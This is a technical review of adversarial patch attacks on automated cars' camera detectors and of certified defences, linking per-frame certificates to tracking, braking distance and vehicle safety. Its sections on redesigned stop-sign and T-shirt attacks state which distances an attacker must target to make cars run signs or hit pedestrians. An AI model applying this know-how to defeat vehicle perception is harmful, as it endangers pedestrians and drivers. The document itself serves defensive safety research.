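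The car could filter out isolated errors by waiting for several alarms in a row before reacting. Waiting for three at ten frames a second would add 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres of travel. It would also weaken the guarantee, because the object would need a certificate in all three frames. The 2023 survey suggests another option, falling back on depth information when the camera's result cannot be certified. This helps only if the same attack does not affect the depth sensor, and the combined system would need its own proof.

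A more useful response might be to treat the region that triggered the alarm as an obstacle. If the detector draws no box around a certified object, DetectorGuard's map always keeps a cluster of marks inside the object's true box. The system could pass that region to the planner as an unknown obstacle, along with the ordinary boxes. An attacker could still enlarge the region or add others, which might make the car brake unnecessarily.

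*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles Architecture*, a project at the Saudi university KAUST, supports this kind of compromise. Its researchers used AI to analyse data from the US road safety regulator and attributed a significant percentage of failures to AI systems that did not deliver results in time, which led to crashes or handovers to the driver. They argue that recognising a camel promptly as a "hard object" is more useful than classifying it correctly too late. A rough region after two passes may likewise be more useful for avoiding a collision than a labelled box after 121.

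## From certified frames to a car that brakes

A conventional automated car brakes only after a tracker has confirmed the object over several frames and the planner has reacted to the resulting track, and the car then needs enough road to stop. A certificate for one frame therefore protects a pedestrian only if the detector also finds the pedestrian in enough other frames, early enough and in roughly the right place.

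### How detections become a track

Trackers typically start a track after H consecutive detections, to filter out momentary false positives, and delete it after R consecutive misses, so that a brief miss does not end a real object's track. Between detections, they predict the object's position from its estimated velocity.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list shorter settings from two open-source driving platforms. Baidu's Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and Autoware.AI uses H = 3 and R = 5.

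The choice of R makes a large difference. If an attack hides an object in 98% of frames, independently of each other, its chance of hiding the object in 60 given consecutive frames is 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%. For six frames, it is 89%.

The length of the gaps in detection can matter more than the total number of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions. Even at low detection rates, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The same 14 misses might do no harm if they were spread over the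 approach.

An attack can also mislead a tracker without causing a long gap. Jia and colleagues tested attacks that displace an object's box on 20 clips of real driving video. On average, displacing the box in two or three consecutive frames was enough to send the track away from the object. The real object then remained untracked until it had H new detections, while the false track could last for R frames. ObjectSeeker's usual certificate does not rule this out, because any box that overlaps the object and has the right label satisfies it.

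### Detections that come too late

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). The table uses the two decelerations in Wang and colleagues' simulations, 6.0 m/s² for hard braking and 3.4 m/s² for gentler braking. It also gives the time a car starting 45 metres away takes to reach its stopping distance.

| Speed | Hard braking | Time left from 45 m | Gentler braking | Time left from 45 m |
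|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 3.1 s | 18 m | 2.4 s |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 2.2 s | 26 m | 1.4 s |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 1.6 s | 36 m | 0.6 s |

Whether the car stops in time depends mainly on frames captured before it reaches the braking distance but close enough for the detector to find the object reliably. If a track first appears inside the braking distance, the car cannot stop in time, although braking can still reduce the collision speed. A car travelling at 35 mph that starts braking hard 10 metres from a pedestrian hits the pedestrian at about 25 mph. Frames from very far away contribute little because the detector may miss the object there even without an attack.

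### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They reproduced five attacks on four detectors as full-size printed signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 45 to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and measured the detection rate in each, calculating each rate from at least 400 video frames.

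Wang and colleagues then transferred these rates to a driving simulator. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the real frames in a band, the simulation randomly dropped 60% of the sign's detections in that band. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The test was closed-loop, since the car's braking changed what it detected next. They ran each setting ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs.

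The most effective attack hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine bands. The other four averaged between 5.2% and 53.3%. None of the five caused a violation. In each case the tracker had found the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needs 15 metres to stop, and under one attack YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it.

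The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect on the detector, because it includes as successes the five distance bands beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never found even a clean sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. Averaged over the four nearest bands, it missed the patched sign in 35% of frames and the clean sign in 24%.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. With ten runs per setting, seeing none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The simulation also dropped detections independently. On a real road, glare or a bad viewing angle affects several frames in a row, which makes long gaps between detections more likely at the same average miss rate. Finally, the remaining detections had the sign's correct position, so the test did not include displaced boxes.

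### Attacks aimed at the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car stops. The table compares the original and redesigned versions. The "critical range" runs from 5 metres to roughly the greatest distance at which each detector finds a clean sign.

| Detector | Frames fooled, all distances | Frames fooled, critical range | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
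|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph comes from a further modified version, because the standard redesign caused no violations at that speed. The comparison includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The original finding of no violations therefore probably does not apply to those speeds either.

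An attack's average success rate over all distances was a poor predictor of whether the car ran the sign. The original attack fooled YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the redesigned attack fooled YOLOv5 in only 62.3% but made the car run the sign in every trial at 35 mph. The car needs 20 metres to stop at that speed, so it must detect the sign from farther away. Between 20 and 25 metres, YOLOv5 detected the sign in 88% of frames under the original attack and 7% under the redesigned one.

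The result also depends on the car's tracker settings and how hard it brakes. At 35 mph with hard braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations with either Apollo's or Autoware.AI's tracker settings. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. A defence could therefore pass a test in one car and fail it in another that uses the same detector.

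Pedestrians were in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a published adversarial T-shirt design. Across three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original design and 82% with a redesigned version. They did not report how often the car hit a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the attack caused.

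Few researchers measure effects on the whole vehicle. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers on attacks that make the vehicle itself fail, although they also filtered by publication venue.

### Why average robustness can mislead

The same problem affects certified recall, because it is also an average over separate images. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at a constant 35 mph, with a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. Between 45 and 4 metres it records about 52 frames, 32 of them before the 20-metre braking distance. Three hypothetical defences show how misleading the average can be when H = 4:

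| Frames certified | Share certified | Track guaranteed in time? |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 frames inside 20 m | 38% | No |
| Every second frame from 45 m | 50% | No |
| The last 4 frames before 20 m | 8% | Yes, just |

The 8% defence guarantees a track just in time, but the 50% defence never certifies two consecutive frames, so it guarantees no track at all. Certified recall would be useful for braking only if papers reported it by distance, along with the lengths of the certified runs and of the gaps between them.

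### Cars that remember signs

Some production cars need to detect a sign only briefly to store it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed signs to four stationary cars of different models for one to three seconds, then hid the signs for up to a minute and drove the cars past the spot. Three of the four stored the sign's position and cleared it only after passing it, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

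With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach. If the sign is visible over a distance d and a car at speed v needs a time t to memorise it, the car has m = d/(vt) chances to do so. Wang and colleagues multiply the attack's success rates over these chances to estimate its overall success rate. If it succeeds half the time at each of five chances, it hides the sign in only 0.5⁵, or 3%, of approaches. An attack that fabricates a sign needs only one success, so at the same rate it works in 97% of approaches. One published hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% per frame over distances up to 30 metres, but an estimated overall rate of only 6.6%.

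A certificate that guaranteed detection throughout one such opportunity would reduce the attack's success rate there, and therefore the whole product, to zero, even if it did not cover the rest of the approach. But the memory would also preserve a fabricated sign, and DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker give no guarantee against fabricated signs. The memory would help less with pedestrians, who may have moved since the car last detected them.

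The road tests do not show how much the memory protects these cars. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each at 5 mph, and 28 failed every time. The other two always succeeded, and both targeted the stop-sign function of a car with a memory. All six attacks on the car without a memory failed. The attackers had no access to the cars' software, so many attacks may have failed simply because they did not work on an unfamiliar detector.

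### Four certified frames in a row

A calculation shows how demanding the tracker's requirement can be. At 35 mph, a car takes 1.6 seconds to travel from 45 to 20 metres and records about 32 frames at 20 frames a second. Suppose that each frame is certified with probability p, independently of the others, and that a track needs H = 4 consecutive detections.

Let qₙ be the probability that n frames contain no run of four certified frames. The first such run ends at frame n if the last four frames are certified, the frame before them is not, and the first n − 5 frames contain no run. For n of at least 5, this gives

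qₙ = qₙ₋₁ − (1 − p) × p⁴ × qₙ₋₅,

with q₀ to q₃ equal to 1 and q₄ = 1 − p⁴. The chance of a certified track is 1 − q₃₂.

Xiang and colleagues reported that ObjectSeeker with YOLOR on VOC had a certified recall of 18.0% for patches over the object and 58.9% for patches far from it. These are the two values used for p. The first row of the table gives the chance of a certified track under the assumptions above, and the other rows change one of those assumptions.

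| Assumptions | p = 18.0% | p = 58.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 frames, H = 4 | 2.5% | 86% |
| 32 frames, H = 3 | 14% | 98% |
| 10 frames a second (16 frames), H = 4 | 1.1% | 60% |
| Gentler braking (11 frames), H = 4 | 0.7% | 44% |

Requiring one fewer detection raises the lower figure more than fivefold. Some systems use an even looser rule. In *AdROD* (2026), for example, the simulated car stops for a sign after three detections within a short time, two of them consecutive.

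These figures are only an illustration, and their least realistic assumption is that frames are independent. Successive frames look alike, so an object that is certified in one frame is likely to be certified in the next. In the extreme case, either all 32 frames are certified or none are, and the chance of a track equals the certified recall. Correlation would then raise that chance from 2.5% to 18% for a patch over the object, but lower it from 86% to 59% for a distant patch.

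The recalls also come from VOC photographs, which were not taken from a moving car. Objects in them are often large, while a stop sign 45 metres away is small and harder to certify. The calculation treats every uncertified frame as a miss, although the detector may well find the object in many of them, so in that respect it underestimates the chance that the car will stop.

However, the calculation ignores that tracks can be deleted. Braking hard from 35 mph takes 2.6 seconds, or 52 frames, and the track has to last until the car stops. If R = 6 and frames are independent, six uncertified frames in a row would occur during braking in about 13% of cases when certified recall is 58.9%, and almost always when it is 18%. The guarantee would then lapse before the car stopped, unless the car kept the object in memory.

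### A certificate for a whole approach

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to connect a detector's accuracy to a car's crash rate. For each dangerous situation, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, engineers identify the patterns of perception errors that would cause a crash, then estimate how often each pattern occurs. In one example pattern, the detector misses objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. These estimates do not hold against an attacker who deliberately causes a pattern, so a certificate would have to prove that no allowed attack can produce it.

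For a car approaching a pedestrian or a stop sign, the statement to prove might be:

*For every allowed patch and every approach in a stated set, the tracker has a sufficiently accurate track before the car reaches its braking distance, and keeps it until the car has stopped.*

The threat model would be one physical patch, seen at changing sizes and angles. The area it covers in the image grows fivefold between 45 and 20 metres. Certificates for single frames can be combined if each covers the patch at its size in that frame. But this assumes the attacker can print a new patch for every frame, while a sticker keeps the same pattern. A pedestrian might therefore be safe even if no single frame can be certified, because there may be no one patch that works in all of them. A proof that used the fixed pattern could cover more of the car's approaches, but it would have to model how the patch looks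 from each position. A patch shown on a screen could change between frames, so its proof would have to allow a different pattern in each one.

The proof would also have to cover every frame the car might record, because a second drive along the same road produces different images. COMMIT's grid method suggests how much computation this could take. At its spacing of 1 centimetre, the stretch from 45 to 20 metres needs 2,500 cells. With 1,000 noisy copies per cell, that means 2.5 million forward passes, which take about seven hours at 10 milliseconds each, for a single path. COMMIT's certificate also does not cover patches. Even for classifiers, Lyu and colleagues leave extending their patch defence to video for future work.

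A limit on position error is necessary because the planner uses the object's position to calculate where to stop. Many systems can estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of a pedestrian Z metres away appear 1,500/Z pixels below the horizon. At 20 metres that is 75 pixels. If the bottom of the box is 5 pixels too high, the estimated distance rises from 20 to 21.4 metres, or from 45 to 53 metres for a pedestrian farther away. Salay and colleagues cite an example requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, which at 20 metres allows an error of less than 2 pixels.

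At 35 mph, the car travels 1.6 metres during every tenth of a second of delay. If ObjectSeeker needs 1.2 seconds per frame, as in the earlier example, it can finish only one frame in the 1.6 seconds the car takes to approach from 45 to 20 metres. With H = 4, its masked boxes could not create a track in time, even if every frame were certified.

For a moving pedestrian, the proof would also have to cover the prediction of where the pedestrian will go. *TrajRS* certifies such predictions against small changes to the sequence of observed positions. A detector certificate could, in principle, bound those changes. If it kept each of eight positions within 0.5 metres of the truth, the l2 error over the whole sequence would be at most 0.5 × √8, or about 1.4 metres. The two proofs could be combined if the predictor's certified radius were larger than that and the tracker added no further error. But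 the tracker can match a box to the wrong object or carry an earlier error forward, so it would need its own bound.

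## Proofs about the vehicle instead of the detector

Some researchers prove guarantees about the vehicle itself, for example that a car never hits a stationary obstacle or that an aircraft stays on the runway. Every such proof still depends on an assumption about perception, such as a limit on the error in a measured distance or a model of the images a camera can produce.

### From a distance error to a safe speed

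Suppose a car starts to brake when the reported distance to an obstacle falls to 40 metres. If perception can overestimate the distance by up to e metres, the obstacle may be only 40 − e metres away at that moment. With a reaction delay L and a deceleration a, the highest speed at which the car still stops in time is

v = √((aL)² + 2a(40 − e)) − aL.

With L = 0.2 seconds and a = 6 m/s², the safe speed is 46 mph if there is no error, 43 mph if e is 5 metres and 32 mph if e is 20 metres. Underestimates only make the car brake too early.

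A certificate for a 2D box limits overlap in the image, not error in metres. With an IoU above 0.5, the bottom edge of the box can still be too high by almost half the object's height. Suppose the car calculates distance from that edge, with a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road. For a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, the edge may be 0.85 metres too high, and the car overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.5 / (1.5 − 0.85) = 2.3. A pedestrian reported at 40 metres could be 17 metres away, which lowers the safe speed to 30 mph. For a lorry 3.5 metres tall, the edge could be above the horizon, so the certificate sets no limit on the distance error.

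### Perception contracts

A perception contract generalises the braking calculation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map from each true state of the vehicle to a set of outputs that perception may produce. In the braking example, it maps a true distance d to every reported distance between d − e and d + e. A contract has to meet two conditions:

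- Conformance: in every safe state and every environment considered, the real output of the perception system lies in the set.
- Correctness: whichever output from the set the controller receives, the vehicle stays in the safe states.

Correctness involves no neural network, so engineers can prove it with established methods from control theory. Conformance is harder to prove, and researchers have so far checked it only against data. Together, these steps show that the car is safe if its perception is as good as it was on that data. A detector certificate could help prove conformance only if it covered every image the camera might record at each distance.

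*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) studied lane keeping in this way, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) did the same for an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates. The second study also found conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the vehicle unsafe.

Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while the car is driving. A second network infers which true states are plausible given the reported one, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In simulated cruise control with a YOLO detector, this correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because conformance did not hold. An attacker would try to cause the same kind of failure by producing errors that the sample did not contain.

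In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) estimated the probability of a crash instead of proving safety. They fitted a model to a YOLOv3 detector's misses on KITTI and used it in a simulated emergency-braking scenario. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crash. About 1,100 simulations that concentrated on long runs of misses gave an estimated probability of five in a quadrillion. The estimate is so low because the model draws each frame's miss separately, so it would be meaningless if a patch hid the car ahead in 20 consecutive frames.

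### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) leaves the neural network out of the proof. The design has a mission layer, which is an ordinary driving system (Baidu's Apollo), and a safety layer with its own LiDAR-based obstacle detector. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the mission layer has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes the car. The safety layer does not classify obstacles, because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is.

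The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm based on geometry. A spinning LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, each of which hits the road or an obstacle. The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points, which is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface. It marks the start of an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

Bansal and colleagues prove when the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, and the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle is α. The slope first changes by α and then by 90° − α, so at least one change is 45° or more and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, α itself must exceed 10°. The beam angles therefore determine how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection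 at each distance. They also prove results for leaning or raised obstacles, sloping roads and noisy measurements.

The main theorem turns this range into a speed. The car avoids every stationary obstacle of at least a stated height, even if the mission layer misses it, as long as its speed stays below

√((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where D is the guaranteed detection range minus a safety margin. (The paper prints the last term inside the root, but its derivation puts it outside.) For the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues obtained a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 40 mph, in their simulated set-up. This corresponds to a detection range of only about 21 metres. The simulated LiDAR reaches 100 metres, but the gaps between its 32 beams widen with distance.

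The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Every beam returns from the first solid surface it meets. Fog and dust can prevent this, and so can very reflective, absorbent or transparent materials.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 17 cm at 75 metres for the LiDAR on Waymo's cars.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For the same LiDAR, this excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, although extra sensors could cover them.
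- The obstacle is stationary or moving away, so the theorem does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The safe speed in the simulated set-up would fall to 27 mph in haze and 8 mph in dense fog. The calculation assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the safety layer's measured worst case was 0.048 seconds, not counting the wait for sensor data. At ten LiDAR scans a second, that wait could bring the total delay to 0.148 seconds, which would lower the clear-weather limit from 40 to 37 mph.

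The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps that group points and filter noise, so tests of the whole algorithm still matter. Bansal and colleagues ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recorded drives. Of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles. This is good evidence for clear weather, although the algorithm's designers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

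They also ran 2,400 closed-loop simulations in which a car approached a stopped vehicle. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stopped vehicle from the mission layer's output. Below 17.71 m/s, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the first moment, so the deletion caused no additional collisions. Above that speed, the deletion did cause additional collisions.

A patch that hides a pedestrian from a camera network does not change the shape that the LiDAR measures. The theorem would therefore hold for a stationary pedestrian whatever the patch looked like, which no certificate for a camera detector achieves. But Bansal and colleagues exclude attacks that send false signals to the LiDAR, and an attacker could also cover an obstacle in material that absorbs the LiDAR's light.

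### Certified Control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot be simple enough to verify while also catching most dangers and avoiding needless interventions. In snow, for example, a simple monitor either brakes for snowflakes or ignores so many points that it may miss a motorcycle. Perception Simplex, a monitor of this kind, braked somewhat more than the mission layer alone in a test without injected faults.

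The monitor in Certified Control does no perception. The main controller has to give it evidence that the proposed action is safe, in this case a selection of LiDAR points that the sensor has digitally signed. The monitor then checks that

1. every point is at least the stopping distance away,
2. the points span the cross-section of the lane, and
3. no gap between neighbouring points is too large.

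If the sensor detects a point beyond the stopping distance, the line to that point is clear. If the gaps between these points may be at most 20 cm wide and 30 cm high, no obstacle both wider and taller than that can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked a beam.

The controller can use any method to select the points, including a neural network. It may leave out snowflakes, but leaving out a pedestrian creates a gap too large to pass the check. A patch that fools the camera network would not close that gap. The guarantee depends on the sensors, brakes and low-level controls working, but not on any assumption about the perception software.

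The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly, and used an automated solver to confirm the safety argument for up to 100 points. On a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted the evidence despite falling confetti, which stood in for snow. It rejected the evidence when the controller had wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for branches. These were demonstrations, and the paper reports no error rates.

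The guarantee does not cover obstacles that are tall but very thin, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. A fault in the controller can also stop the car on a clear road, which is dangerous on a motorway.

### Networks that steer from images

In some vehicles, a network maps camera images to steering without a separate distance estimate. A proof about such a vehicle needs a description of every image the camera might deliver. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, called a generator, to provide this description. Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, whose controller reads an 8-by-16-pixel image. The generator produces such an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that capture other variations, such as the visibility of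 the centre line.

Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of steering angles and then every cell the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this, they showed that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width stays on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

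The proof covers the closed loop, but only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. The training images came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator. The proof would not cover a sticker on the runway, or even different weather.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described generators of this kind as the state of the art. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied a similar idea to driving, but verified only the network's commands and left the car's motion to future work. *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Lami and Merola, 2025) also gives guarantees about the network's behaviour, which are probabilistic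 and cover imperceptible changes to the image.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to connect such bounds to lane keeping. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph. At many points along a route, they took one image in clear conditions and one of the same view in fog, at night or with a low sun. They used bound propagation to calculate limits on the network's steering output over every blend of the two images in each pair.

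If a steering error Δ persists for T seconds at speed v, the car drifts sideways by about

v²T²Δ / (2 × wheelbase).

The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. With T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable steering error is 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues compared this limit with the average steering deviation over the whole route. They chose T to match the point at which simulated cars began to leave the lane, so the rule linking steering error to lane keeping is empirical, not proven.

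The rule worked fairly well. The method certified five of 12 combinations of network, road and poor visibility. The car kept its lane in all five, although it used up the entire margin in one. It left its lane in five of the seven combinations that the method did not certify.

One of those failures points to a weakness in the averaging. A network trained only on clear images left the lane on every lap of the second road when the sun was low, even though its average deviation in that condition was only 37% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to a blend of 60%, at which the deviation reached 187% of the limit, but the car drove in the full low-sun condition. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average, or the car may have seen views outside the analysis once it had drifted. The same could happen to a network that the method certifies.

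### Bounding the total reward

Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy to maximise a reward, which might rise with progress and fall sharply after a collision. CROP, which Fan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses randomized smoothing to bound the total reward of a run under attack. It assumes only that the attacker's change to each observation stays within an l2 budget, not that perception is accurate.

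One version adds noise to every observation and applies the percentile argument from median smoothing to the total reward. If the attacker may change each of H observations by ε, the combined change can reach ε√H. The median reward under attack is then at least the clean reward at the percentile

Φ(−ε√H/σ).

With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, this is the 0.2nd percentile for four frames. For the 32 frames of the earlier stop-sign approach, it is below one in a quadrillion, too low to estimate with any realistic number of simulations. Another version certifies individual actions and searches every course of events that the uncertified actions allow. With two possible actions in each of 32 frames, there could be four billion courses of events to search.

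A reward bound also has to rule out collisions. A high enough bound does this if the penalty for a collision is larger than the total reward a run can otherwise receive. But a bound on the median reward still allows a collision in up to half of the runs, so a useful guarantee would need to bound a much lower percentile, which makes the sampling problem worse.

### Box margins from conformal prediction

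Conformal prediction provides an error limit that holds at a chosen rate on ordinary data. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies it to existing detectors without retraining them. The method uses labelled calibration images to choose the confidence threshold, a margin around each box and a set of plausible labels for each object.

For the margin, let Lᵢ be the loss on calibration image i, for example 1 if an enlarged box fails to contain its object and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the smallest margin for which

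(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the permitted average loss, and B is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the unknown loss on the new image. With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, the margin may fail on at most 49 of them. The expected failure rate on a new image is then at most 5%, however accurate the detector is.

This gives engineers a figure with a known statistical meaning to use in a safety argument. The earlier camera, for example, has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If a pedestrian is 40 metres away and the bottom edge of the box is at most 3 pixels too high, the car overestimates the distance by at most 3.5 metres. Engineers can use that value in the braking formula.

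The 5% failure rate is an average over images, so it may be higher for distant pedestrians or at night. Failures may also cluster in successive frames. Engineers could instead treat each complete approach to a pedestrian as one calibration example and count it as a failure if the margin fails in any frame. They would then need at least 19 recorded approaches for a 5% failure rate, and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate.

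None of this protects against an attacker. The guarantee requires the calibration and test images to be drawn independently from the same distribution, and an attacker who chooses the test image breaks that requirement. A patch could push the box beyond the margin in every frame, even though the margin failed on only 5% of ordinary images.

Median smoothing has the opposite limitation, since it bounds how far an attack can move a box but not how far the box predicted without an attack is from the true one. Developers could calibrate a margin for this second error on a smoothed detector and add it to the certified range. The wider range would cover both kinds of error, but only for boxes that the detector still finds and for attacks within the tiny l2 limit.

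### What standards and vehicle rules ask for

The main standards and rules call for evidence about both components and vehicles, but none requires a certificate of the kind described here. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in glare. It calls for verification of both the sensing function and the integrated vehicle, but excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the risk that errors in AI components make the vehicle behave unsafely. Developers can specify robustness as one of a component's properties, and must argue how those properties make the vehicle safe.

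UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept with tests of the complete vehicle. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks but does not set a robustness score for detectors. A manufacturer could submit certified recall as evidence about a component under either regulation, but would still have to show what it means for braking. Ghalan and colleagues stress that "certified" in their work means only that a bound stayed below a threshold, not that anything is approved for the road.

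## Closed-loop driving tests of defences

Nobody appears to have tested how a car behaves when it drives with a certified camera detector. ObjectSeeker, DetectorGuard, PatchCleanser and median smoothing have no published closed-loop tests, either in the CARLA simulator or with the driving software Apollo, Autoware or OpenPilot. A thesis or a manufacturer's unpublished work may contain a test that this report missed.

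Two studies come close to a closed-loop test of a certified defence. The safety layer in Perception Simplex braked a simulated car, and its LiDAR algorithm has a proof, but Bansal and colleagues deleted obstacles from the main system's output instead of attacking a detector. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector in closed loop. Their system, DGSP, processes a low-resolution image and works out where an unseen object would change the braking decision. It then examines only those regions, and the objects that determine the current decision, at high resolution. They proved that, under stated conditions, the car brakes exactly as it would if the detector had processed the whole image at high resolution. The theorem does not cover attacks. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the high-resolution detector, DGSP reproduces the mistake.

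One likely reason for the gap is that most certified defences are too slow for real-time use. Another likely reason is that no certificate covers the whole perception stack, from the camera to the tracked object. Even for attacks, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found a lack of research into why some attacks fool a network without making the vehicle fail. They also excluded several papers whose claimed real-world evaluation consisted only of photographing the surroundings with a camera mounted on a car.

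### Tests of empirical defences

Some empirical defences have come closer to a road test, but in the following three studies the defence had no influence on the car. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on recorded video and still images in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated cars in *AD²*, then built a network that raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) ran their alarm while the simulated car was driving in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*.

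| Defence | Source | Test of the defence | Outcome | Influenced the car? | Attacker adapted to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, retraining, image repair | Chen and colleagues | Recorded video, still images | Predicted distance, stop-sign detection | No | No |
| AD² | Sahu and colleagues | Recorded simulator images | Images classified correctly | No | No |
| PoseGuard | Zhang and colleagues | Live simulation | Runs with an alarm | No | No |
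| Perception Simplex | Bansal and colleagues | Live simulation | Collisions | Yes | No, deleted detections only |

Chen and colleagues tested OpenPilot's neural network, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The attacks altered the pixels on that vehicle in every frame. The table gives the average error in metres under the strongest attack. A positive error means the network overestimated the distance.

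| Defence | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −21.3 |
| Adversarial training on several attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 |

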